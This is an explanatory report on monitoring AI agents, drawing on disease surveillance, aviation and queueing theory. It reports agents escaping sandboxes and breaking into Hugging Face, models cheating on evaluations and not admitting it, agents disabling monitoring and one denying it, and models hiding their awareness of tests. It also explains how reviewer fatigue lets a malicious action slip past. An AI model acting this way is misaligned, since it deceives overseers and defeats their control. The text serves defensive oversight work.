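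None of these rules accounts for urgency. When losses grow steadily with delay, staff should rank cases by the loss from an hour's delay divided by the review time, and start with the highest. Operations researchers call this the cμ rule. The developer's two-stage alarms were worth about 200 units each for C and 400 for D. If a C alarm loses all its value in 13 hours, each hour of delay loses about 15 units. If a weapons plot takes 60 days, an hour's delay on a D alarm loses about 0.3 units. Staff should therefore open the C alarm first, even though the D alarm is worth twice as much. A steady stream of C alarms could then keep D waiting indefinitely, so the developer should also set a maximum wait. A 24-hour limit for D would keep the loss from waiting to about 7 units per alarm.

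### Ranking by what could have happened

Ranking alarms by severity requires choosing how to measure severity. An agent that escapes from its sandbox and does nothing further has caused no harm, so a queue ranked by actual harm would place its alarm below one for a misreported task.

Under Regulation (EU) 2020/2034, European aviation authorities classify a reported event by how bad the worst likely accident would have been if the event had escalated, and how close the event came to that accident. They judge closeness by which safety barriers remained, such as procedures, warning systems and the crew's last chance to recover. For example, if two airliners pass dangerously close to each other, the worst likely accident is a collision that kills hundreds. The event gets a much higher risk score if a pilot avoided the collision by chance than if an air traffic controller noticed the problem early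 and several other barriers were still in place.

The agent that one of OpenAI's teams saw on the internet in late May 2026 can serve as a test case. The worst likely outcome was a break-in at another organisation, and the barriers looked like this:

| Barrier | State in late May |
|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Failed |
| Monitors for misaligned behaviour | Not running |
| Staff | Saw the agent, but the leaders who later handled the incident didn't know why it mattered |
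| The outside organisation's own defences | Untested |

The only barrier still fully in place belonged to someone else, so the event should have gone near the top of the queue. Using the invented developer's figures, if one escape in 20 leads to a break-in, and a break-in causes 50,000 units of harm, an escape has an expected loss of 2,500 units. That is 25 times the harm from a confirmed case of B (destroying a user's data).

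It is easy to give the event a high score now, knowing what happened in July. Reviewers who score events as they come in will disagree more, and some will be able to imagine a catastrophe behind every alarm. Asking for the worst *likely* outcome limits this. Counting the barriers does too, because a frightening event with four working barriers still gets a modest score.

### Reports that skip the queue

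Some events deserve attention before they are scored. The European Medicines Agency receives well over a million reports of suspected side effects a year. Its routine screening looks for reactions that people report unusually often with one medicine, so a new problem normally stands out only after several reports. The agency therefore also keeps a list of "designated medical events", which its staff examine whatever the statistics show, even if there is only one report. The list includes acute liver failure, aplastic anaemia (in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells) and Stevens-Johnson syndrome (which makes the skin blister and peel).

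Severity alone doesn't qualify a condition for the list. Stevens-Johnson syndrome is rare, and medicines cause many of the cases, so a single report is real evidence against the drug. Heart attacks kill far more people, but a single report of one is weak evidence because they are common among people who take no medicine.

An AI developer could apply both tests. An agent that switches off its own monitoring, or logs in with a password it took from another user, has few innocent explanations, so a single case should go straight to a person. A network scan might be equally dangerous, but security staff run scans every day, and sending each one for immediate review would soon fill the reviewers' time with routine work. The standard for immediate review is stricter than the harm threshold for the separate watch list. Mode D belongs on that list, but many of its signs, such as questions about toxic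 chemicals, are too common among students to justify immediate review.

### Tired reviewers

All these rules assume that a review is equally good whenever it happens, but people who have already read 200 false alarms may not read the next one carefully. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) modelled how this affects a common safeguard that requires a coding agent to get a person's approval before taking a risky action.

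Turan labelled 125 possible actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge, and had a language model score their risk. Actions above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest went ahead automatically. The reviewer made no mistakes in the first *C* reviews. After that, each review lowered the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%.

| Reviews before fatigue, *C* | Safest share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the reviewer sees everything |
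|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety peaks somewhere below full review, because sending the reviewer too few actions lets dangerous ones go ahead automatically, while sending too many leads the reviewer to approve dangerous ones without noticing. The miss rates are high because the examples are difficult, and Turan stresses that the shape of the curve follows from the assumed reviewer fatigue.

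Whether full review does worse than partial review also depends on the order of the reviews. If the reviewer took the riskiest actions first, full review would never be worse in this model, because adding safer actions at the end couldn't reduce the attention paid to the dangerous ones. Approval requests arrive one at a time while an agent waits, so nobody can sort them this way. People can sort alarms in a queue, as far as urgency allows, which gives the invented developer another reason to rank alarms before anyone starts reading them.

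An attacker could also exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In a simulation with *C* set to 25, a guard that sent 88% of routine actions for review let the malicious action through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. A guard that sent 26% resisted the attack until there were about 100. An AI agent could evade its monitors the same way by setting off trivial alarms.

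Evidence from hospitals supports the assumption that attention declines. In 2015, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues studied video recordings from a children's hospital and found that nurses responded more slowly to a patient's monitor the more needless alarms they had been exposed to in the previous two hours. In 2017, Jessica Ancker and colleagues reported that primary-care clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a computer's reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit. Both studies were observational, so some of the effect may have other causes. Clinicians who get many reminders may be right to think that most of them don't matter.

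Laboratory work suggests that people also miss more targets when targets are rare, a problem shorter shifts wouldn't solve. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in images resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. About one in 125 alarms from the developer's two-stage monitor for C is a real case, so even a rested reviewer might miss a good share of the break-ins that reach the top of the queue.

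None of these experiments varied how many cases people reviewed and then counted the disasters they missed, so the best review load for AI alarms is still unknown. A developer could start to measure it by comparing how often reviewers catch known failures early and late in a shift.

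## Checking that a silent monitor is working

If the invented developer's staff go a year without confirming a break-in (mode C), there may have been none, or the monitor may have missed them all. At the assumed rate, the two-stage monitor should pass on about four real cases a year. If the cases are independent, a working monitor has about a 1.5% chance of a silent year, so the developer would have good reason to check both the monitor and the assumed rate. For weapons help (mode D), a silent year is almost no evidence, because even a perfect monitor would probably find no case in a century.

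### Counting the paralysis that isn't polio

Wild poliovirus is endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan, so nearly every other country expects to find no cases. The disease is also easy to miss, because only about one in 200 infections in people without immunity causes paralysis, and the paralysis looks much like that of other conditions, such as Guillain-Barré syndrome. WHO's *Global guidance for conducting acute flaccid paralysis (AFP) surveillance* (2026) therefore calls for doctors to report every child under 15 with acute flaccid paralysis, a sudden floppy weakness, whatever the suspected cause. A laboratory then tests the child's stool for poliovirus.

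After polio has gone, other diseases still cause the same kind of paralysis. Each country must find at least one non-polio case a year for every 100,000 children under 15. This minimum rises to two in countries at risk and in some WHO regions, and to three in endemic countries and areas with outbreaks. A polio-free country with 10 million children under 15 and a minimum of one should find at least 100 cases a year. If it does, it would probably also have found a child with polio. If it finds only 12, the absence of reported polio cases is very weak evidence that the country has no polio.

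Once the child is found, stool samples need to be taken soon, because the virus becomes harder to detect with time. WHO also wants at least 80% of cases to have two samples, taken at least 24 hours apart and within 14 days of the start of paralysis.

Suppose the virus infects 1,000 children without immunity and paralyses five. A country that finds and correctly tests 60% of such paralysis cases has about a 1% chance of missing all five, while a country that finds and correctly tests 10% has a 59% chance.

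WHO's guidance has several other checks that an AI developer could copy. Clinics and hospitals send a report every week even if they have seen no cases, so officials can tell a site with nothing to report from one that has stopped reporting. Officials review any district that has found no cases for six to 12 months when it should have found at least one, which the guidance calls "silent". Officials also investigate figures that look too good. If nearly every case has its samples on time, staff may be leaving out late cases or changing the dates.

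England's rate is far below the minimum. It recorded eight cases in children under 15 in 2025, or 0.08 per 100,000, according to the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) report *Analysis of acute flaccid paralysis and myelitis* (2026). The comparison is a little unfair because England leaves out cases with a known non-infectious cause. But UKHSA accepts in *Acute flaccid paralysis and myelitis (AFP/M) in England* that doctors may have under-reported the condition, and reporting became a legal duty in April 2025. England can also find the virus in other ways, such as testing sewage, which detected a vaccine-derived poliovirus in London in 2022 although doctors had reported no paralysed patients.

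Even a country that meets the minimum can miss polio. In August 2016, Nigeria reported cases in Borno state after two years without any. Genetic sequencing linked the virus most closely to a strain last seen there in 2011, so it had been circulating unnoticed for about five years. Nigeria as a whole had been finding far more non-polio paralysis than the standard required. But health workers couldn't reach large parts of Borno because of the Boko Haram insurgency, and the national figures didn't show the gap.

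### A harmless event for an AI monitor

Paralysis works as a check on polio surveillance because doctors report it before they know whether it is polio. An AI equivalent would have to be common and reach people by the same route as the catastrophe. A monitor that flags thousands of misreported tasks (mode A) each week may still miss every break-in.

For mode C, the monitor's own false alarms are probably the best sign that it is working. Authorised security tests and blocked attempts to reach the internet can look like the start of a break-in until somebody checks. The first-stage monitor raises about one false alarm per 1,000 sessions. If that rate halved, chance could not explain the drop, and the developer would have to find out whether its agents were behaving differently or the monitor had stopped reading some sessions.

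The developer should also break the false alarm rate down by team, as polio officials do by district. A team with 5,000 sessions a week should get about five false alarms. It has less than a 1% chance of getting none in a week, so two weeks without any would justify calling the team.

The difficulty is knowing what rate to expect. Polio officials have decades of data from many countries on how often other diseases paralyse children, and biology changes slowly. An AI monitor's false-alarm rate can change with every new model, so the developer would have to keep resetting the expected rate.

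Cheating on tests could serve as a second indicator. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models 475 times each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). A developer could run the same tempting tasks every week, have people count the cheating in a sample, and check that the monitor finds it too. AISI did something similar when it tested its monitor on cheating that people had identified, though it still treats its measured rates as lower bounds. Asking the models whether they cheated is a poor substitute, since they admitted to wrongdoing less than half the time.

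Cheating is also closer to mode C than most common failures are. During one AISI test that had no solution, a model set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems.

Another check is to compare the monitor's flags with a source that doesn't depend on transcripts, such as network logs. The developer's agents reach the internet without permission about 104 times a year. If 50 of these escapes appear in the logs and the monitor independently flagged 40 of those 50, its recall for escapes is about 80%. The estimate will be too high if both sources tend to miss the same escapes.

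Mode D has no equally good indicator. The monitor should regularly flag chemistry questions that turn out to come from students, and if it stops flagging them, something is wrong. But someone planning an attack may deliberately avoid such questions.

### How much a silent year should reassure

Countries that export livestock have to show that their herds are free of certain diseases, so animal-health agencies have a formal way to work out how much evidence a lack of detections provides. Martin, Cameron and Greiner (2007), in *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources*, set out a method for representing each source of evidence as a tree of the steps between an infected animal and its detection. Analysts estimate the probability of each step and multiply the probabilities along each branch.

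For mode C, suppose the monitor covers 90% of sessions, its two stages send reviewers 81% of the break-ins in those sessions, and reviewers recognise 82% of the break-ins they receive. The chance of detecting a break-in is then 0.9 × 0.81 × 0.82, or about 60%.

The analysts also have to choose the lowest level of disease that counts as present, since no realistic survey can rule out a single infected cow. *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling* sets that level at 0.2% of herds for two cattle diseases, so "free" means below 0.2%. The developer might choose one case a quarter, or one in 13 million sessions.

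Let *p* be the probability, before the quarter starts, that the failure is absent, and *s* the chance of detecting it during the quarter if it is present. After a silent quarter, Bayes' rule gives:

new *p* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*))

This assumes that staff investigate the alarms and dismiss the false ones. The table starts from a 50% probability that the failure is absent.

| Silent quarters | Belief if the chance of detection is 60% | Belief if it is 10% |
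|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 71% | 53% |
| 2 | 86% | 55% |
| 3 | 94% | 58% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 60% |

With the weaker monitor, the developer would need 35 silent quarters, or almost nine years, to become as confident as it would after one year with the better monitor. The starting belief also matters. If the developer began at 10%, four silent quarters would raise its belief to 81% with the better monitor and 14% with the weaker one.

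The method also allows for a disease arriving between surveys, just as an AI developer has to allow for new models introducing a failure. Suppose each quarter's releases have a 10% chance of doing so. With the better monitor, four silent quarters would raise the developer's belief that the failure is absent to only 90%, and further silence could never raise it above about 93%. With the weaker monitor, belief would fall to 45%, because each quarter's new models would lower it by more than a silent quarter raised it.

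The chance of detection can also vary a lot from place to place. *A novel approach to assess the probability of disease eradication* (Anderson, Ramsey and colleagues, 2013) calculates the probability that areas of New Zealand were free of bovine tuberculosis, which possums carry there. It accounts for how far possums range and how likely a trap is to catch one, since an empty trap is weak evidence about possums that never go near it. Similarly, a lack of alerts from a monitor that reads only coding sessions is weak evidence about what agents do in evaluations.

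For mode D, the calculation tests a weaker claim than the one the developer cares about. Four silent quarters could justify confidence that D happens less than once a quarter, but D's assumed rate is about 770 times lower.

### Planting cases

All these results depend on the chance of detection, which AI developers often don't know. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. The most direct way to measure a monitor's recall is to plant cases and see how many it catches. Airports do this with software that adds images of guns and bombs to X-rays of real bags.

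If a monitor catches all 30 planted cases, the rule of three puts its miss rate below 3/30, so its recall is at least about 90% with 95% confidence. One miss would lower that bound to about 85%, and two misses to about 80%. The developer would need about 300 cases without a miss to show recall of at least 99%.

Planted cases should go through the whole process, including human review. Planting two break-ins a week would give the invented developer 30 in 15 weeks. If the monitor caught them, about one in six of the alarms for C that reached reviewers would show a break-in, compared with one in 125 normally. Seeing break-ins more often might also make reviewers less likely to miss them, since people tend to miss rare targets.

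The 90% applies only to failures like the planted ones. Suppose half of all real break-ins resemble those, and the monitor catches 95% of them but only 20% of the rest. Its real recall is then 57.5%. Auditor agents can help by finding failures the developer's staff hadn't thought of. OpenAI uses the failures its auditors provoke to test whether its safeguards would detect and contain them.

To test a monitor, a developer can plant a recorded transcript or give a live agent an opportunity to misbehave. The live test is more realistic in principle, since the agent can respond to what happens, but models increasingly suspect they are being tested. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). At that rate, the model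 would consider this in about 29 of 30 live tests, and those 29 would be weak evidence of how well the monitor works on agents that think they aren't being tested.

The developer can't rely on discarding the tests where the model voices suspicion, because the model may recognize a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites figures showing that the older Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

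It isn't clear which way suspicion biases the results. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test is for, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models. For a monitor, suspicion matters mainly if it changes how visible the misconduct is. An agent that writes less about its plans when it suspects a test would make the monitor look worse than it is, while one that treats the test as a game and plans openly would make it look better.

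OpenAI has proposed that developers track how often models recognise tests and set limits that would block further work, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Tracking this rate would at least show how quickly evidence from tests is losing value.

### Replaying the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI has tested its expanded monitoring on the incident that prompted the expansion, by replaying the recorded behaviour of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the breach (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*). OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to interrupt the agents before they reached external services (The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after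 agents breach restricted environments*).

This is good news, but one success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with recall as low as 5%. The roughly 700 agents in the attack don't count as 700 separate tests, because they were working together. OpenAI also knew what the incident looked like when it improved the monitors, so the replay can't show how they would handle an unfamiliar incident. A fairer test would use incidents the monitors' developers had never seen.

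The replay also can't show how live agents might have changed their tactics if OpenAI had paused some of them. It leaves out the staff, who let the test continue after the June alert. And it starts with the monitors running, when the problem in July was that nobody had turned them on for those evaluations.

For these reasons, the live case in September, when a model in training reached the internet, is better evidence. The monitors were on, a person began reviewing the alert within 20 minutes, and OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models. The Tribune reported that the pause lasted 11 days. But one detected escape can't show how often the system works, because unnoticed escapes wouldn't be counted.

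### When monitoring stops

Even a monitor with excellent recall can't catch problems in sessions it doesn't cover. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened monitoring during routine engineering work. In one case, the monitor kept recording problems, but its alerts no longer reached people. In the other, an agent removed the monitor from the software it was working on and later denied doing so, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) reports that OpenAI detected each case on the day it happened.

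OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or have some tendency to evade monitoring. The answer affects the freedom calculation. If agents drop monitoring at random in 1% of sessions, the developer loses 1% of its recall. But if half the agents that break into another system turn off the monitor first, the two-stage monitor's recall for C falls from 81% to about 40%, even though it still covers nearly all sessions.

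OpenAI found that agents had launched new work with monitoring switched off in several cases. All internal use of Codex must go through an automated reviewer, which OpenAI has updated to block attempts to disable monitoring. The company also plans to require a documented case that monitoring is adequate for each type of work, and to automatically stop any work that doesn't meet this requirement. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tested an earlier version of the monitoring system for three weeks and found gaps, most of which OpenAI says it has since fixed.

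The weekly "zero" report used in polio surveillance would help with only one of the October cases. If every running workload had to send one, the developer would notice the workload without a monitor, provided its list of workloads came from an independent source such as computing bills. But in the case where the alerts stopped, the monitor was still running and could have kept sending zero reports. To find that fault, the developer would have to send regular test alerts and check that a person receives them.

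## Where the comparison with disease surveillance holds and where it fails

Three practices from disease surveillance carry over to AI with modest changes: ranking threats on several criteria, inspecting risky groups most, and counting cases of paralysis from other causes to check that polio surveillance is working. Epidemiologists also turn patchy reports into rates and trends, and two groups of researchers tried to do the same for AI in 2026. Their methods suit harms that already happen often. Catastrophic failures are harder to track, partly because software differs from disease in ways that change how a developer should monitor it.

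### Six phases for AI incidents

Public databases collect news reports of AI incidents. If the number of reports rises, AI may have become more dangerous, more people may be using it, or journalists may be paying it more attention. To separate these explanations, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, sort each type of harm into one of six phases, much as health agencies do in an epidemic:

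1. *No evidenced occurrence:* nobody has recorded a case, perhaps because nobody noticed one.
2. *Rare occurrence:* cases are sporadic, at a very low rate for the amount of use.
3. *Rapid expansion and unmitigated:* cases grow faster than use, without effective controls.
4. *Endemic and unmitigated:* the rate has settled at a high level.
5. *Endemic and mitigated:* cases continue, but safeguards have made them rarer and milder.
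6. *Rare and mitigated:* cases are few and mild, and the safeguards work.

The team first uses the dates of reports to estimate when the events happened. It then divides the number of cases by a measure of use, such as miles driven. If media attention seems to distort the counts, it also uses Google searches to adjust for that.

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check the results, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues took 75 incidents between July 2014 and February 2025 from the AI Incident Database, which relies on news reports. There were none in 57% of the months. The mean reporting delay was 170 days, but the team's fitted curve implies a median of about 17, so some very late reports must raise the mean.

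The researchers then applied the same phase rules to the news data and to the mandatory collision reports from 2019 onwards. The two sources put a month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, when chance alone would give 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 if agreement is perfect, was therefore:

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The collision reports also showed five abrupt changes in the rate, and the news data showed only two of them.

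Abraham and colleagues concluded that models alone were inadequate and that panels of experts should decide the phase, with the models as one input. They haven't convened a panel, but they worked out what experts could infer from the news reports, and picked out Waymo's early tests in 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and its withdrawal in October 2023. Their reasoning is sensible, but it is a weak test of the idea because the same researchers had analysed the collision data. As they acknowledge, these events mark changes in how much the cars were driving, which are little guide to the danger per mile.

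### Harm per use

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) use a simpler scheme. They compare two periods to see whether people are using the system more and whether the harm per use has risen.

| | Harm per use is rising | Harm per use is falling |
|---|---|---|
| Use is growing | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Use is shrinking | Concentrating | Receding |

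If the data can't support both answers, the harm is "unclassifiable".

Their main example is conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A reply counts as harmful if the chatbot encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them. Nobody publishes the totals, so the researchers combined estimates of chatbot use with OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

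| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with harmful replies | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with harmful replies | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Use grew and harm per use fell, so the team classed the harm as "mitigating", even though 1.6 million more conversations went badly. Allowing for uncertainty, the team put the probability of "mitigating" at 59%, "unclassifiable" at 32% and "escalating" at 10%.

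The fall in harm per use depends almost entirely on OpenAI's own tests, because the estimates of how many people use chatbots largely cancel out of that ratio. In those tests, undesired replies fell from about 60% to 20% and then 8% as the company changed ChatGPT's default model during 2025. OpenAI ran the tests on conversations it called challenging, so the true number of harmful replies could be much lower. The researchers also had to assume that other companies' chatbots improved at the same pace.

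### Failures with no incidents yet

Both methods depend on counting cases. They would work well for the invented developer's mode A (misreporting finished work), but mode C (breaking into an outside system) happens only about five times a year. Even if that rate never changed, about 36% of pairs of consecutive years would have at least twice as many cases in one year as in the other. Mode D (real help towards a mass-casualty weapon) would almost certainly have no cases in either year, so there would be no trend to classify.

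Mengesha and colleagues make no estimate if experts can't agree or if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, and the three expert estimates for D already differ by exactly that factor. They also say their method won't identify new ways for AI to cause harm.

Abraham and colleagues go further and suggest that harms in the first two phases "may require only passive horizon scanning", so that investigators can concentrate on harms that are spreading or endemic. This would be a mistake for D, because the phases depend mainly on how often a harm occurs. D would stay in the first phase for a century or more, even though its expected loss is twice that of A. An agency that used the phases to allocate its staff would need a separate list for catastrophes.

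The methods would be more useful for precursors. The developer's agents reach the internet without permission about 104 times a year, which is often enough to track. If both that number and the number of sessions doubled, the agents would be no more prone to escape, but the developer should still expect twice as many break-ins.

### When every copy has the same flaw

Failures across copies of an AI model resemble harm from a contaminated batch of medicine more than they resemble an epidemic. The copies share the same flaws, so thousands can fail on the same day without any contact between them. Infections usually spread from person to person, and people differ in how susceptible they are.

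Case counts are misleading when one fault causes many cases. Suppose mode B's 50 weekly cases of destroyed data come from faults that each affect 25 sessions at once. An average week would have two such faults, and about one week in seven would have none. If the cases were independent, a week with no cases would almost never happen. The developer should therefore count faults as well as cases.

How regulators should count such failures isn't settled. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model spread across many deployments. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticise draft EU reporting guidance for assuming that a single system fails on a single occasion. The Hugging Face break-in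 would fit that assumption badly, because about 700 agents joined it over several days.

Identical copies also make repairs much faster. Vaccinating a population can take years, but a developer that runs its own model can replace it everywhere within days. The first confirmed case is therefore very valuable if it reveals the cause. Fixing a fault behind half the cases of B would avert 2,500 units a week for as long as the fault would otherwise have lasted.

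Withdrawing or repairing a system after a failure works only while somebody controls the copies. Abraham and colleagues point out that Uber suspended all its self-driving operations after a fatal crash in 2018. But people had copied deepfake software thousands of times before any authority tried to control it, and no regulator can recall those copies. In their adjusted data, deepfake incidents rose in March 2022 and stayed at the higher level for the remaining 43 months. Rules on a single platform could still help, and a TikTok policy in 2020 coincided with a significant fall. But a developer that lets people download its model can't count on a later repair reaching everyone, so it should look harder for catastrophic flaws before release.

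An update can also spread a new fault to every copy at once, and it makes old measurements obsolete. Someone who used OpenAI's July 2025 figure of 60% for the rate of undesired replies would have overestimated that rate threefold in August and more than sevenfold in October. Developers need to record which model version each failure came from and restart the count when the version changes. Epidemiologists also have to do this when a new variant appears, but much less often.

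### Recording everything

A developer can keep a full record of every session, something no doctor has for a patient. If the developer learns in December how to recognise a new kind of break-in, it can search all 52 million of that year's sessions for earlier cases. An epidemiologist who discovers a new virus can look for earlier cases only if someone stored suitable samples. The developer can also rerun a session many times to estimate how often the model would fail in that situation.

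Transcripts are still an incomplete record because they don't show everything that happened on other people's computers. Sidhu and colleagues note that evidence of one incident may be scattered among the developer, cloud providers and companies that build products on the model. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Even with full recording, outsiders need a phone number they can call to report incidents.

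Privacy limits how much a developer should keep. Disease-reporting laws let agencies collect sensitive records, but mostly about particular diseases, whereas an AI monitor may read a user's medical worries, legal problems and business secrets. Removing names helps less than it seems to. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from data that a company has tried to anonymise.

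If the hypothetical developer deleted sessions after 30 days, its users would be better protected, but there would be only about a one-in-three chance that the sessions left to search included any past case of C. Random reviews also intrude on users, because staff read sessions that nobody had reason to suspect.

A reasonable compromise would be to keep records of the developer's own internal agents for much longer than the developer keeps customers' conversations. Internal work usually contains less personal information, and the Hugging Face break-in came from internal tests. This wouldn't help with D, where the evidence is in users' conversations.

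### Who has to report

Disease surveillance relies heavily on legal duties to report, such as the duty to report even a single case of smallpox. Comparing news reports with mandatory collision reports suggests how much goes unreported without such duties. AI developers have some reporting duties, but these cover few events.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Usual deadline | Would it cover the Hugging Face break-in? |
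|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | Probably not |
| Changes recommended to California | Proposal | 48 hours | Probably |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 | 7 days | Probably |
| OpenAI's disclosure scheme | Voluntary | 6 or 12 business days for simpler cases | Yes, but probably more slowly |

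SB 53 also requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and a large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). But the law counts loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. In August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks, so it is a serious weakness that the law didn't require a report on the year's best-known AI incident.

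SB 53 does cover one kind of event before any harm occurs. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. One of the agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring later denied doing so, which might count as this kind of deception. OpenAI would be the first to judge whether it materially increased catastrophic risk.

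New York's deadline is much shorter. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), companies must report within 72 hours of establishing that an incident happened or learning enough to reasonably believe one did, and fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. The Legal 500's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the reporting duty applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Sidhu and colleagues found that the final version of the act adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident, so New York will get faster reports of the same few events. A similar Illinois law starts in 2027 and adds independent audits.

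In the EU, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must report serious incidents to the AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has a mandate to combine these reports with those that go to national authorities, or to publish them. The EU's rules for ordinary software are closer to disease reporting. Since September 11, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*.

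California may widen its law. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The recommendations came in November and include broader reporting and the 48-hour deadline (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). OpenAI has asked the state to require monitoring of advanced models during training and evaluation, in addition to reporting (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Such a rule would have applied to the tests that OpenAI left unmonitored in July. The federal bill would cover models that try to evade human oversight (Gladewater Mirror, *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*).

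Until the laws change, most of what outsiders learn about such incidents will depend on what companies choose to publish. Under OpenAI's scheme, any employee can flag a case, and staff who are overruled can appeal to senior leaders. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Kai Chen as saying that the industry has no explicit disclosure standards. A developer that publishes nothing may have had no incidents, failed to detect any, or kept them quiet.

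Openness can also put a developer at a disadvantage. When California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the break-in and called it one of 80 known incidents, the company replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major lab has found (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Whatever the merits of the case, other developers will have noticed the risk of being the most open. A legal duty to disclose that applies to every developer would reduce this disadvantage. Abraham and colleagues also suggest protecting companies from liability when they disclose near misses.

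A duty to report precursors would probably be the most useful addition. The invented developer could send its regulator a monthly summary of about nine unauthorised escapes onto the internet. Regulators could then compare developers and question any that reported none. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for reporting AI near misses, although other high-risk industries routinely collect such reports.

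### Threats that respond to the monitoring

Natural selection can favor strains that surveillance misses, even though viruses and bacteria can't read a surveillance plan. In 2006, Swedish laboratories discovered a strain of chlamydia that lacked the piece of DNA two widely used tests were designed to detect. It was much more common in counties that used those tests, because infected people there tested negative and went untreated.

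People who misuse AI can adapt on purpose and much faster than pathogens can, and a capable model might too. The Tumbler Ridge attacker, for example, opened a second account after OpenAI banned her first. Inspecting the riskiest activity most is the right approach if the threat stays where it is, but the developer has to allow for a threat that moves in response.

Suppose a developer has two channels to watch but can inspect only one. Undetected misuse causes a loss of 3 in the first channel and 2 in the second, and inspecting a channel always prevents the loss there. If the developer always inspects the first channel, a misuser who knows this will use the second, and the loss is 2. If the developer instead inspects the first channel with probability *q* and the second with probability 1 − *q*, the expected loss is 3(1 − *q*) when the misuser chooses the first and 2*q* when they choose the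 second.

| Chance of inspecting the first channel | Expected loss if the misuser picks the first | Expected loss if they pick the second | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 40% | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 0% | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The worst case is smallest when the misuser gains nothing by switching:

3(1 − *q*) = 2*q*, so *q* = 0.6

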